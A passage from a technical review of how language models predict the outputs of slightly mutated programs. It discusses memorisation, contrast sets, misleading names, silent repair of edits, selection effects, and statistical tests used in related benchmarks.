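| Renamed variables and functions | 0.548 | 0.811 | 0.558 | 0.786 |
| About one line in ten rewritten | 0.517 | 0.766 | 0.522 | 0.721 |
| About half the lines rewritten | 0.483 | 0.730 | 0.490 | 0.666 |

The probability signal is weak even before any edit, and rewriting one line in ten nearly removes it. ReCaLL weakens less, but Li and colleagues suspect that it partly detects the date of the code, because the new code it places in front of each function comes from the same recent period as the new functions.

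One of the other methods is closer to mutation. It hides parts of a function, has a second model fill them in, and compares the probabilities of the original and altered versions. For instance, it might turn `return a + b` into `return a - b` in a function called `add`. If training had made a model favour the exact text it saw, these changes should lower the probability of training functions much more than that of new ones. The method averaged only 0.574 on Python functions, so the difference is small.

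These results make it unlikely that mutants are hard because they differ from code the model has memorized, at least for functions like those Li and colleagues collected. A model could memorize a textbook function more strongly if it appears thousands of times in the training data. The detection scores also do not measure general familiarity, since models also assign high probabilities to new functions made of common patterns.

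A sudden drop in performance after an edit would be hard to interpret in any case. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made gradually larger changes, of a kind a person would ignore, to the inputs of eight code models and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. This drop reached 0.8 on some benchmarks for StarCoder but stayed below 0.4 on most for Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers point out that a large drop can mean either that the model memorised the original or that it never learned the underlying skill.

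### Contrast sets

Language researchers had already built tests in which the text stays ordinary but the correct answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) addresses the concern that models learn shortcuts from regularities in a dataset. Test questions usually come from the same source as the training questions, so the shortcuts work on them too and inflate the scores. The paper's remedy is to change a test question slightly so that the correct answer changes but the misleading regularities remain.

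Formally, let x be a test item, and let d be a measure of how far apart two items are. A contrast set for x is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the correct answer for x′ and usually differs from the correct answer for x. A mutant fits this definition. Here x is a program with its input, d counts the edits, and the rule that the two outputs must differ guarantees a new answer. The function's name, its arguments and the shape of its loop are the regularities that stay in place.

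One of their examples concerns grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the word "with" attaches to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to "demanded". Both are normal English sentences, but a leading parser (a program that works out sentence structure) got every version right in only 17.3% of the sets of similar sentences. It had apparently learned which word "with" usually attaches to after "demanded talks" and ignored the rest of the sentence.

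Gardner and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets. On DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic about a passage, a strong model of the time fell from 79.9 to 54.2 points. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, model accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. So a model can lose accuracy after a small edit even when the text stays natural and people do about as well as before.

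Gardner and colleagues had experts write the edits by hand, because a tool that changes the correct answer usually has to work out the new one, and so must already be able to do the task. For programs, the Python interpreter supplies the new answer. But Gardner and colleagues also recommend that an edit test the same skill as the original question, which an expert can ensure and a mutation tool can't. For example, the edit that made `maximizeTheProfit` write to a negative list position brought in a rule of Python that the original never used.

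They also count a set as correct only if the model gets every version right. Yang and colleagues report separate averages for originals and mutants, which can hide a lot. If a model gets a share *p* of originals and *q* of mutants right, the share of pairs in which it gets both right lies between

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

For GPT-4o on common functions, *p* is 100%, so the share must be 80.1%. For DeepSeek-Coder-33B on the sampled programs, where the two rates were 45.8% and 45.5%, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 45.5%. A share near the top of that range would mean the model can trace some programs and not others. A share near the bottom would mean that a one-token edit usually decides whether the model gets a program right, even though the two rates are almost equal.

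### Plausible programs that are wrong

Contrast sets show that ordinary text can mislead a model by looking familiar. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* shows the same for code written by language models. Gu, Li and colleagues call a program a counterfeit if a model produced it under normal conditions and it is wrong but passes a weak check.

The researchers took 200 attempts at each HumanEval and LeetCode problem from several versions of Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, using a setting at which the models mostly choose likely tokens. They counted a wrong HumanEval program as a counterfeit if it passed at least 10% of the tests in an enlarged suite, and a wrong LeetCode program if it finished within the time limit. They kept five correct programs and five counterfeits for each problem. For the output-prediction test described earlier, which left out the problem descriptions, they also removed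 programs that needed long runs or complex arithmetic. The set of HumanEval programs from Code Llama 34B, for example, has 1,406 items.

On that test, models often gave the output of a correct program when a counterfeit returned something else. GPT-4 made some of its errors even though its written steps were partly right. One counterfeit is meant to sort the numbers at even positions of a list and leave the others in place. It recombines the two groups with Python's `zip`, which stops when the shorter group runs out, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [1, 2]. GPT-4 stated that `zip` stops at the shorter list, then answered [1, 2, 3], the output of a correct program. In another case, it seems to have followed the comments in the code instead of the code.

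The same models also had trouble detecting incorrect programs. When Gu, Li and colleagues showed them the problem description and asked whether a program was correct, Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek's 33B model and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of their errors came from accepting counterfeits as correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. Models were also usually worse at repairing a counterfeit than at writing a new program.

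So the counterfeits were not unusual text for most of the models, yet models still gave the output expected from a correct program instead of the counterfeit's actual output. This suggests that reversion doesn't require improbable text. However, a model wrote each program with the problem description in view, and the text may be less probable without it. But if improbable text were the main cause, a model should do better on its own counterfeits than on those of other models, since its own consist of tokens to which it assigns high probability. Gu, Li and colleagues found no sign that models treat their own programs differently. The models may have learned from such similar code that each assigns about the same probability to the others' programs as to its own.

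Counterfeits also differ from mutants in that they can be wrong in several places or follow a completely mistaken plan. Gu, Li and colleagues say it is unclear how counterfeits compare with bugs planted in correct code. The open models had to answer without writing out their steps, because writing them out had not helped. The function names stayed visible, so they may account for part of the effect.

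### What a preference for the original shows

Yang and colleagues' own evidence that mutants are out of distribution comes from the execution choice test, in which models chose the original common function 79% to 99% of the time but the original sampled program only about half the time. The edits therefore changed something models can detect in common functions but not in sampled programs.

The worked example in the prompt is a concern because the program chosen in it resembles Python's `capitalize()`. The two programs in the example differ in one word, much like an original and its mutant. The rejected program capitalises every letter, as Python's equally well-known `upper()` does, so the example favours familiar-looking code even over a version that returns an equally familiar result. It would not have this effect on random programs, which don't resemble any particular code, so the even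 split on those programs doesn't show that the example was harmless.

GPT-4o and the reasoning models showed the preference without seeing an example, so it doesn't depend on one, but what it measures is less clear. A model might choose the original because its text is more probable, or because it notices that two functions called `slice` differ in one comparison and picks the one that does what a slice should do. The instruction to run even incorrect code as written may encourage the second, because a model could take it as a hint that one of the two is faulty. Random programs have no evident purpose, so neither version looks faulty, and models should choose about evenly.

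Both explanations predict the same percentages. Showing the versions side by side also makes the edit much easier to notice than in execution prediction, where a model sees only one version. A strong preference therefore shows that models can tell which version is standard when they have both, but not that they found the mutant unusual when they saw it alone. The preference is at least as consistent with the edit making a familiar appearance misleading as with it making the text improbable.

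### Mutants that are also common programs

Some edits turn one familiar program into another. The examples in this table are worked out by hand, and each changes one operator or number.

| Original function | Edit | What the mutant does | Input | Outputs (original, mutant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | `>` to `<` | sorts in descending order | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3], [3, 2, 1] |
| Find the largest element | `>` to `<` | finds the smallest element | [4, 1, 6] | 6, 1 |
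| Keep numbers where `x % 2 == 0` | `0` to `1` | keeps the odd numbers | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [2, 4], [1, 3] |
| Find the first position where a value could go in a sorted list | `<` to `<=` | finds the last such position | 3 in [1, 3, 3, 5] | 1, 3 |

Python's standard library includes both functions in the last row, as `bisect_left` and `bisect_right`. None of these mutants contains unusual code, and a descending bubble sort still fits its name.

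A model can get these mutants right without tracing the program. It can recognise a descending sort from the `<` in a bubble sort and give [3, 2, 1] without following any swaps. This is better than ignoring the edited token, but if many mutants are like this, scores on mutants overstate how well models trace code, and the gap between scores on originals and mutants understates how much models rely on recognition.

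How many mutants match a known function depends partly on the list of replacements, which Yang and colleagues don't publish in full. If `>` can only become `>=`, the first two rows of the table can't occur, because the procedure rejects edits that leave the function's output unchanged. The last row needs only a change from `<` to `<=`, which is the paper's example. The common functions include ten sorting algorithms, so a wide list of replacements could produce several descending sorts. A tester could reduce the problem by reporting results separately for mutants that match a known function on many inputs.

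### When models train on mutants

A program that is out of distribution for one model may not be for the next, because developers can add mutants to the training data. They have good reason to do so, since a mutation tool makes thousands of them with almost no effort.

*Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, 2026) applies small edits to loop invariants. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it, and a program called a verifier uses it to prove that the code is correct. Suppose a loop raises `idx` from 0 until it equals the length of a list. Then `idx <= length` is a valid invariant. Changing `<=` to `<` makes the condition false after the last pass, so the verifier rejects it.

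They define 26 such edits and apply them to invariants in programs that have already been verified. Each rejected mutant becomes a training example, together with the verifier's error message and the original invariant, which the model should learn to produce. They also include examples in which an invariant is missing. After training, their best version of Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, supplied invariants that verified 50.8% of 472 test programs at the first attempt, up from 8.1%. A small Qwen model rose from 9.3% to 53.6%. Mutants with several edits were better training examples than those with one. The missing-invariant examples also contributed to these gains.

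King and Koutavas mutate conditions used in proofs, not the code that runs, but the same approach would work for execution prediction. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of originals and mutants of `slice`, each with its true output. The name, arguments and input are the same in both groups, but the outputs differ, so a guess based on those features alone is right at most half the time. Training would reward the model for reading the comparison signs. It could learn to trace the loop, or just a narrower rule, such as that `>` in place of `>=` drops the first element. High scores on more mutants of the same kind would not show which it had learned, but a test with kinds of edit absent from training might.

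Training on mutants could also increase reversion. In the invariant data and in training to repair planted bugs, the correct response to a mutant is to restore the original. In execution prediction, doing so is the mistake counted as reversion. For a model trained heavily on repair, mutants might therefore be well within the training distribution, and the model might still give the answer for the corrected program, especially if it writes few steps before answering.

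Programs with planted bugs are already public. Gu, Li and colleagues mention HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of HumanEval solutions into which people inserted errors. As Djiré and colleagues note, developers of code models often disclose little about their training data, so an outside tester usually can't find out whether a model has seen mutants or what it learned to do with them. Making new mutants for each test prevents exact copies from leaking into training data, but developers can easily reproduce five fixed kinds of edit in training.

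## Other explanations for wrong answers on mutated programs

A model that answers [30, 40, 50] for the mutant of `slice` may have recognised a familiar loop, relied on the function's name, or detected the edit but treated it as a typing error. Reversion can't separate these causes because they all produce the same wrong answer. Besides unequal trace length, the gap in accuracy could also come from the filter that selects test pairs, from memorised answers that raise the scores on originals, or from chance.

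### Misleading names

The mutant of `slice` keeps its original name, which no longer describes what the function does. Many other mutants also have misleading names, because GPT-4o gave the common functions meaningful names throughout. The sampled programs have names like `f1`, arguments `a1` and `a2`, and variables such as `v1`, so no edit can make their names misleading.

The comparison between the two collections is weaker because the sampled programs have uninformative names as well as unfamiliar code, unlike the common functions. If names alone caused the reversions, there would still be a large gap on common functions and almost none on sampled programs. The LeetCode solutions don't show which explanation is right, since their function names are descriptive but their variable names are often only a letter or two long.

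A model that bases its answer on a name isn't tracing the program either, so the error still counts against it. But if models do this, the mutants may test how they handle misleadingly named code more than how they handle unfamiliar code.

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes a model that was given a Java function called `binomialCoefficient` with the inputs 3 and 2. The model explained that there are three ways to choose two things from three, and answered 3 without following the loop. After a tool replaced the names and added useless code, the model traced the conditions and the loop and again got 3. If an edit started the loop's counter at 1 instead of 0, the loop would never run and the function would return 1, but a model that relies on the name would still answer 3.

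Other researchers have measured the effect of names by changing them without changing the program's behaviour. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked seven small models for the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested larger models on 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench solutions. Both studies tried uninformative names and misleading ones, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs.

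| Model | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *20 short functions* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| *96 LiveCodeBench solutions* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 75.5 |

On the short functions, uninformative names made almost no difference, while misleading ones lowered the two best models' scores by 11 to 12 points. The other five models scored below 24% whatever the names were. Most of the DeepSeek model's drop came from JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, the language of the mutation test, its score fell only from 70% to 65%. The students who had done the same tasks in an earlier study scored 40% with the original names and 38% with misleading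 ones.

The LiveCodeBench results don't fit this pattern. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did worse with uninformative names than with misleading ones, which is odd if a misleading name makes a model more likely to answer wrongly. In many of these solutions, the variable names may give too little information about the program for a replacement to mislead a model.

Rong and colleagues found a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which had to judge whether a stated fact about a program's output was true. Renaming alone lowered its accuracy from 76.5% to 40.2% on a Java version of HumanEval, and from 83.1% to 74.5% on a Java version of CRUXEval. Guessing would give 50%, so losing helpful names can't fully explain the 40.2%. The model may have favoured one answer or failed to give a usable one. When the researchers shifted the model's attention towards the code that links input to output, its accuracy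 on the renamed HumanEval programs rose to 78.3%, so the programs themselves were not too hard for it.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether wrong names steer answers. They replaced the names in functions with names from an unrelated piece of code, then asked models to choose between the correct description and a description of the unrelated code. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76% of the time with the borrowed names. In a separate experiment on summarising code, replacing the function's name did more harm than replacing an argument or a variable. The function's name is also the one most likely to become false in a mutant.

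However, wrong names had little effect when the answer was available in the nearby code. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable, such as text or a number, in places where the surrounding lines determined it. Changing the variable's name raised or lowered accuracy by about 3 points at most. In execution prediction, the code also fully determines the answer, but a model usually has to follow many more steps to find it.

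There is little evidence on newer models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. This does not show that false names would change the model's prediction of what a program returns.

The control is to rename both the original and the mutant neutrally. For `slice`, the function becomes `f1`, its arguments become `a1`, `a2` and `a3`, and the condition becomes `i >= a2 and i < a3` in the original and `i > a2 and i < a3` in the mutant. Then

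effect of names ≈ gap with real names − gap with neutral names.

If the names cause the reversions, renaming should shrink both the gap and the reversion rate towards their values on sampled programs, whereas if the familiar loop causes them, both should stay about the same. A tester needs to check the mutants' scores as well as the gap, because renaming could narrow the gap by making the originals harder. The neutral names should also be easy to tell apart. When Le, Pham and colleagues used names made of similar-looking characters, GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench fell to 68.7%, possibly because it confused one variable with another.

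Yang and colleagues did not run this control, and it would be cheap to add.

### Silent repair

A model might treat `i > start` as a mistake for `i >= start` and trace the repaired loop correctly. Like misleading names, this silent repair would cause many reversions on common functions and few on sampled programs, which have no evident purpose to restore. Neutral renaming would probably reduce it too, since a name like `f1` gives less evidence of the function's intended behaviour. But silent repair also requires the model to detect the edit, and its written steps may show this.

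*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in mathematics and puzzles. The researchers altered 164 well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. One was the rabbit puzzle that leads to the Fibonacci numbers, changed to include a pair of rabbits that is "permanently infertile". A reasoning model treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and gave the usual growing sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which a model took for a typo.

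To separate missing a condition from overriding it, Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the early part of each response registered the altered condition. They then calculated

p-pass@1 = correct responses that register the condition ÷ all responses that register it.

On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B registered the condition in 96% of responses with reasoning on and 84% with reasoning off. Of the responses that registered it, only 38% were correct with reasoning on, compared with 74% with reasoning off. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to discard the condition after registering it.

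Yang and colleagues found that reasoning models reverted less than conventional ones on mutated code, the opposite of what we would expect if this habit carried over. Both studies tested QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On the altered puzzles, 39%, 52% and 59% of their responses that registered the condition were correct, respectively, but the models reverted on at most 3% of mutated common functions. They may have reverted so rarely on code because `>` has only one meaning in Python, while an English sentence can be reinterpreted. The instruction to execute the program exactly as written may also have helped.

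Such instructions do not always work. When Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the altered competition problems contained no typos and that it must follow the stated conditions, its accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, depending on the wording. The margins of error were 6 to 8 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The conventional models in the mutation test may therefore have repaired some programs despite the instruction, and the published scores can't show how often.

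Silent repair is a failure to follow instructions if the model detects the edit and interprets it correctly but answers for a different program. The answer is wrong, because the question was what this program returns, but the error doesn't show that the model can't trace the code. If the model doesn't detect that `>=` has become `>`, the failure is in its reading or reasoning. The distinction matters less to someone using a model to find a bug, since silent repair hides the bug in both cases.

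A tester could apply Jang and colleagues' measure to code by checking whether the model's written steps describe the edited line correctly before it gives its answer. Written steps are an imperfect record of how a model reached an answer, so a second control would help. The prompt could ask both what the program returns as written and what its author probably intended it to return. A model that had been silently repairing mutants should answer both correctly. A model that had missed the edit would probably give the original program's output twice, although asking about the author's intention might itself prompt the model to look for a fault.

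### Programs and edits that pass the filter

By the earlier estimate, about a third of the common program-input pairs dropped out because they had no mutant that ran and changed the output. These pairs are probably not a random sample. For example, a function that joins two lists by appending every element of each in turn cannot enter the test, because it has no operator, number or keyword that the procedure can edit. Functions with many comparisons and arithmetic operations usually can enter.

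The filter also favours edits that often change the output, such as `and` to `or`, and inputs that expose an edit. An edit that makes a bubble sort stop one pass early has no effect on a list already in order, but it can leave [3, 2, 1] unsorted, so the reversed list is more likely to stay in the test.

Dropping both versions of a pair keeps the two scores comparable, but the filter leaves only edits that change the output. Suppose that half of the edits that run leave the output unchanged, and that a model gets all of those right and 80% of the others. Its accuracy over all edits that run would be 90%, but its test score would be 80%. The test therefore overstates how often a random small edit leads to an error, though it correctly measures accuracy on edits that change the output.

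Selection could also distort comparisons between collections, because each collection loses different programs and ends up with a different mix of edits. A tester could check this by reporting accuracy on the originals that dropped out and separate results for the five classes of edit, but Yang and colleagues report neither. Selection would be a minor concern if the dropped and retained originals had similar scores and the gap was similar in every class.

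### Inflated scores on the originals

A 20-point gap between scores on the originals and the mutants may mean that the edit caused a fifth of the answers to go wrong. It may also mean that the model was never good at tracing this kind of code, and that recall had hidden this by raising its score on the originals.

Memorised answers are the simplest form of such inflation, and they could affect results on the LeetCode items. Each item uses an input from the question's public test cases, and every correct solution returns the same output on that input. A model that remembers this output can therefore answer without reading the code. Its answer then counts as correct on the original program and as a reversion on the mutant.

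Le, Pham and colleagues looked for memorised answers by giving programs new inputs that should produce new outputs. They left out programs with only a few possible outputs, where a match could easily be accidental. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output from the dataset 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick nine times. With misleading names, the counts fell to two and three. The researchers conclude that familiar names help models retrieve stored answers. If so, neutral renaming would reduce score inflation from recall as well as misdirection by names, and a smaller gap after renaming could have either cause. The counts are small, though, and DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old LiveCodeBench output.

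A public benchmark doesn't necessarily produce inflated scores. When Djiré and colleagues made small changes to benchmark inputs, models' performance dropped by only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that researchers often suspect has leaked into training data. The drop was 0.5 to 0.8 on other program repair benchmarks and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security fixes. Inflation therefore has to be measured for each model and benchmark. None of these results concerns execution prediction.

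Memorised answers are less likely for the common functions, because GPT-4o made up their inputs for the study. Recognising the function can still inflate the scores. Let *t* be a model's accuracy on equally complex code that offers nothing to recognise. Then

gap = (original correctness − *t*) + (*t* − mutation correctness).

The first bracket is how much recognition raises accuracy on the originals, and the second is how much the misleading appearance reduces it on the mutants. The model's accuracy on the original sampled programs roughly estimates *t*. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

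| Model | Original common functions | *t* | Mutated common functions | Gain on originals | Loss on mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 24.6 | 31.6 | 60.8 | -7.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7 | 45.8 | 37.3 | 45.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 | 76.4 | 68.1 | 22.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 91.3 | 80.1 | 8.7 | 11.2 |

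On this estimate, most of DeepSeek-Coder-33B's 54-point gap comes from inflated accuracy on the original programs. This is compatible with its 54% reversion rate on mutants, because many of those reversions may be on programs it would have got wrong even if it had traced them. For GPT-4o, more than half of the gap comes from lost accuracy on mutants, so inflation can't be the whole explanation.

The values of *t* are uncertain because the sampled programs differ from the common functions in style, length and operations. The negative loss for DeepSeek-Coder-7B suggests the sampled programs are harder than the common functions, at least for that model. If they are harder for every model, the true gains are smaller and the true losses larger. A better estimate would use programs that match the common functions in length and steps executed but have neutral names and no standard purpose.

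To test for memorised answers, a tester could keep each original program and its mutant but use several new inputs on which their outputs differ. If memorised answers had raised the scores, accuracy should fall on the originals and stay about the same on the mutants. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by a large amount on new inputs to CRUXEval programs, though memorisation may not be the cause.

### Sampling error

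Another set of programs would have given slightly different scores. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

For a score of 70% on 300 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300), or about 2.6 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 65% to 75%. Collecting five responses to each item removes some of the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't increase the number of programs tested.

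A model that misreads a sampled program will often fail on all of the program's three inputs, so the 300 items in that collection are not independent. If *r* is the correlation between results on the same program, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 2*r*). With *r* at 0.5, it rises from 2.6 to 3.7 points. If each program's three results were always identical, the standard error would be 4.6 points, the same as for 100 independent items.

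Errors of this size could easily explain the largest gap on sampled programs, which is 3.5 points, but not the gaps on common functions, which are at least 20 points for every conventional model. GPT-4o's gap of 9.8 points on LeetCode solutions from after the cutoff falls in between. Its standard error is about 3.7 points if the two scores are treated as independent, and larger if solutions to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

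Some of the execution choice results are based on far fewer answers. GPT-4o was right every time it chose a mutated common function, but it chose one only 1.9% of the time. The original 336 pairs, each shown in two orders, would give at most 672 answers, so the perfect score is based on at most about 13 answers, and probably closer to the nine estimated earlier.

In execution prediction, GPT-4o got 80.1% of these mutants right. If that were also its true accuracy here, it would get 13 answers in a row right about 6% of the time (0.801¹³), and nine in a row about 14% of the time. The score of 100% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o handles mutants better when it chooses them. The evidence is even weaker because the same pair can appear twice among these answers, once in each order.

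A paired test makes better use of the data, because every original has one mutant with the same input and nearly the same text. Some pairs are easy in both versions and some are hard in both, and these reveal little about the edit. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the model gets exactly one version right. If *b* is the number with only the original right and *c* the number with only the mutant right, the test statistic is

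(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

Values above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the edit made no difference. The next table shows two invented results for 300 independent pairs. In both, the model gets 75% of originals and 70% of mutants right.

| Invented result | Both right | Only original right (*b*) | Only mutant right (*c*) | Neither right | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
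| A | 205 | 20 | 5 | 70 | 9.0 |
| B | 160 | 65 | 50 | 25 | 2.0 |

Result A is good evidence that the edit lowers accuracy, while result B could easily be chance. A test that ignored the pairing would give the same weak evidence in both cases, because the 5-point difference would have a standard error of 3.6 points. With the pairing, the standard error in result A is 1.6 points.

Yang and colleagues publish only averages, so readers can't run this test on most of their results. They can for GPT-4o on common functions, because it got every original right. It got the mutant wrong in roughly 46 of about 230 pairs, and there were no pairs where it got only the original wrong, which rules out chance.

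McNemar's test needs one right or wrong result for each version, but Yang and colleagues collected five answers. A tester with the full data could subtract the mutant's score from the original's within each pair and average the differences. The tester could then estimate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole programs at random, keeping each program's inputs together, and measuring how much the average varied. Shen and colleagues, whose 317 variables came from 217 projects, used McNemar's test on the paired answers and similarly grouped variables from the same project when calculating their intervals.

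## What other altered-program tests have found

Researchers have used behaviour-changing edits to test more than output prediction. They have also asked models whether an edited program still fits its description, which of several edits changed its behaviour, and what tests would catch the fault. Other tests change something else, such as the variable names, the input, the wording of the prompt or the rules of the language.

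### Does the code still match its description?

In *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, Li and Shin (2024) showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a function's description and code, and asked them to answer 1 if the two matched completely and 2 if they didn't. The functions came from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in six programming languages. Li and Shin made 38,018 mutants using four kinds of edit, then randomly drew 100 for each combination of language and kind of edit, 2,400 in total. They limited each answer to one token, so neither model could write out any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of mutants for which each model answered 2.

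| Edit | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an arithmetic operator | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Change a fixed value, such as 10 to 9 | 20.7 | 84.0 |
| Replace a comparison | 25.7 | 81.5 |
| Delete a statement | 51.3 | 85.2 |

Both models are several generations old. GPT-4 did worst on edits to comparisons, even though these could have large effects. In the paper's example, `a < b` becomes `a >= b`, which reverses the condition for every pair of numbers, while the edit to `slice` matters only when two numbers are equal. GPT-4 also did worse on Java (77.8%) than on Python (89.3%).

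Some of the answers scored as GPT-4's errors may have been correct. An equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original program, so it still matches the description and the right answer is 1, but every mutant is scored as a mismatch. Li and Shin suggest choosing edits that rarely produce equivalent mutants, but they don't report checking whether any of the 2,400 mutants they used were equivalent.

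Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's average from 33% to 85%, which is about GPT-4's level without an example. Li and Shin conclude that a little context greatly improves the model's accuracy. However, the example was a mismatch with the answer 2, which is also the expected answer for every mutant. The score would also rise if the example only made GPT-3.5 answer 2 more often. Li and Shin don't report how many correct programs GPT-3.5 still accepted with the new prompt, which we would need to know to rule this out.

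A similar bias shows up in SCRBench. Saghatchian and colleagues showed models an original program and an altered one, and asked whether the two always return the same output. Half of the pairs were equivalent. GPT-4.1-nano mostly answered "no", whether or not the prompt included a worked example with that answer. With the example, it got 99.3% of the non-equivalent pairs right but only 11.6% of the equivalent ones. Without the example, it got 98.2% and 31.2% right, so the example made the bias worse.

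### Which edit changed the behaviour?

SCRBench has three tasks. In the first, the model decides whether two programs are equivalent. In the second, it names the change that altered the behaviour, and in the third, it lists every change in the order applied. The prompts for the second and third tasks describe all nine possible changes. Saghatchian and colleagues used 4,500 pairs of programs, divided equally among sequences of one, two, three, four and five changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models had a worked example and an instruction to reason step by step.

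| Model | Equivalent or not | Which change | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7 | 93.5 | 26.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2 | 97.1 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7 | 54.4 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 | 22.7 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5 | 61.1 | 20.0 |

Mistral-Small-24B is five points behind the best model on the first task but more than 40 points behind on the second. It named the responsible change in 94.0% of pairs with one change, but in only 34.9% of pairs with five, where the other four are distractions that don't alter behaviour. The model often detected that the behaviour had changed without identifying the cause.

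Instructing Qwen3-235B to reason in writing raised the share of pairs in which it named the responsible change from 43.5% to 93.5%. For pairs with five changes, the share rose from 18.2% to 91.3%.

Even a perfect score on the first two tasks wouldn't show that a model can trace a program. Both versions are in the prompt, so the model can compare the texts and look for a swapped operator. If it knows that replacing `and` with `or` usually changes what a program does and that renaming a variable doesn't, it can often answer without working out any values. Execution prediction is harder to answer this way, because the model sees only one version and has to give its output.

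The third task looks much more difficult than informative. The change that inserts an unused `if` block also creates a variable, which SCRBench names using a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the program's text at that point. Two orders of applying the changes that would otherwise produce the same program can therefore produce different variable names, and the benchmark accepts only the order that produced the name in the prompt. A model would have to compute the hash to identify that order.

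The best model scored 1.1% on sequences of five changes. A model that identified all five but guessed their order would score 0.8% if only one of the 120 possible orders counted as correct. The comparison is rough because some pairs have more than one accepted order, but scores this low don't show that models misunderstand the changes. With two changes, a model that identified both and guessed their order would be right at least half the time. Qwen3-235B scored only 28.6%, so it must have missed changes or favoured the wrong order.

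### Learning the effects of edits

Plein and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from examples how edits change a program's output. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on mutants of the QuixBugs programs, then gave it an edit and the original program's output and asked for the new output. For single edits to programs with simple inputs, accuracy was 33.3% before training. After training, it was 84.3% on the first attempt and 87.1% with up to five attempts per item.

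The paper also reports 95% for single edits, but this includes mutants that crash or never finish. The trained model recognised 99% of those, which raised the average.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to new programs. Plein and colleagues used 80% of their samples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and they don't report keeping any program entirely out of training. The samples come from 31 programs, about 67 from each, so the model had probably trained on dozens of mutants of each program in the test set, many of them with the same inputs. It could have learned which outputs a particular program's mutants tend to return.

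The results for mutants with two or three edits fit this explanation. Accuracy rose to 96.8%, although one would expect more edits to make the output harder to predict. Plein and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger training set, which came from 74,158 samples. With so many mutants of so few programs, a test mutant may also return the same output as a similar mutant in the training data when an extra edit doesn't change the output.

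The same training helped with two reverse tasks, in which the model is given the output a developer wants. Its success at finding the line to change rose from 9.6% to 82.6%, and its success at writing a program that behaves as intended rose from 12.8% to 68.5%. Both gains have the same problem of programs shared between training and test. A better test would hold out whole programs and also some kinds of edit. It would also be easy to count how often the untrained model repeated the original output when predicting an effect, since the prompt for that task includes it.

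### Writing tests that catch mutants

Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026), in *STMutants*, used mutants for their original purpose, which is to measure how well tests catch bugs. They made ten single-edit mutants of each of 11 programs in Structured Text, a language for industrial machine controllers, and kept 108 whose effects reach an output. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tests for the original programs, and the researchers ran those tests on the mutants. The models never saw the mutants, although the abstract says that they predicted which ones a test suite would catch.

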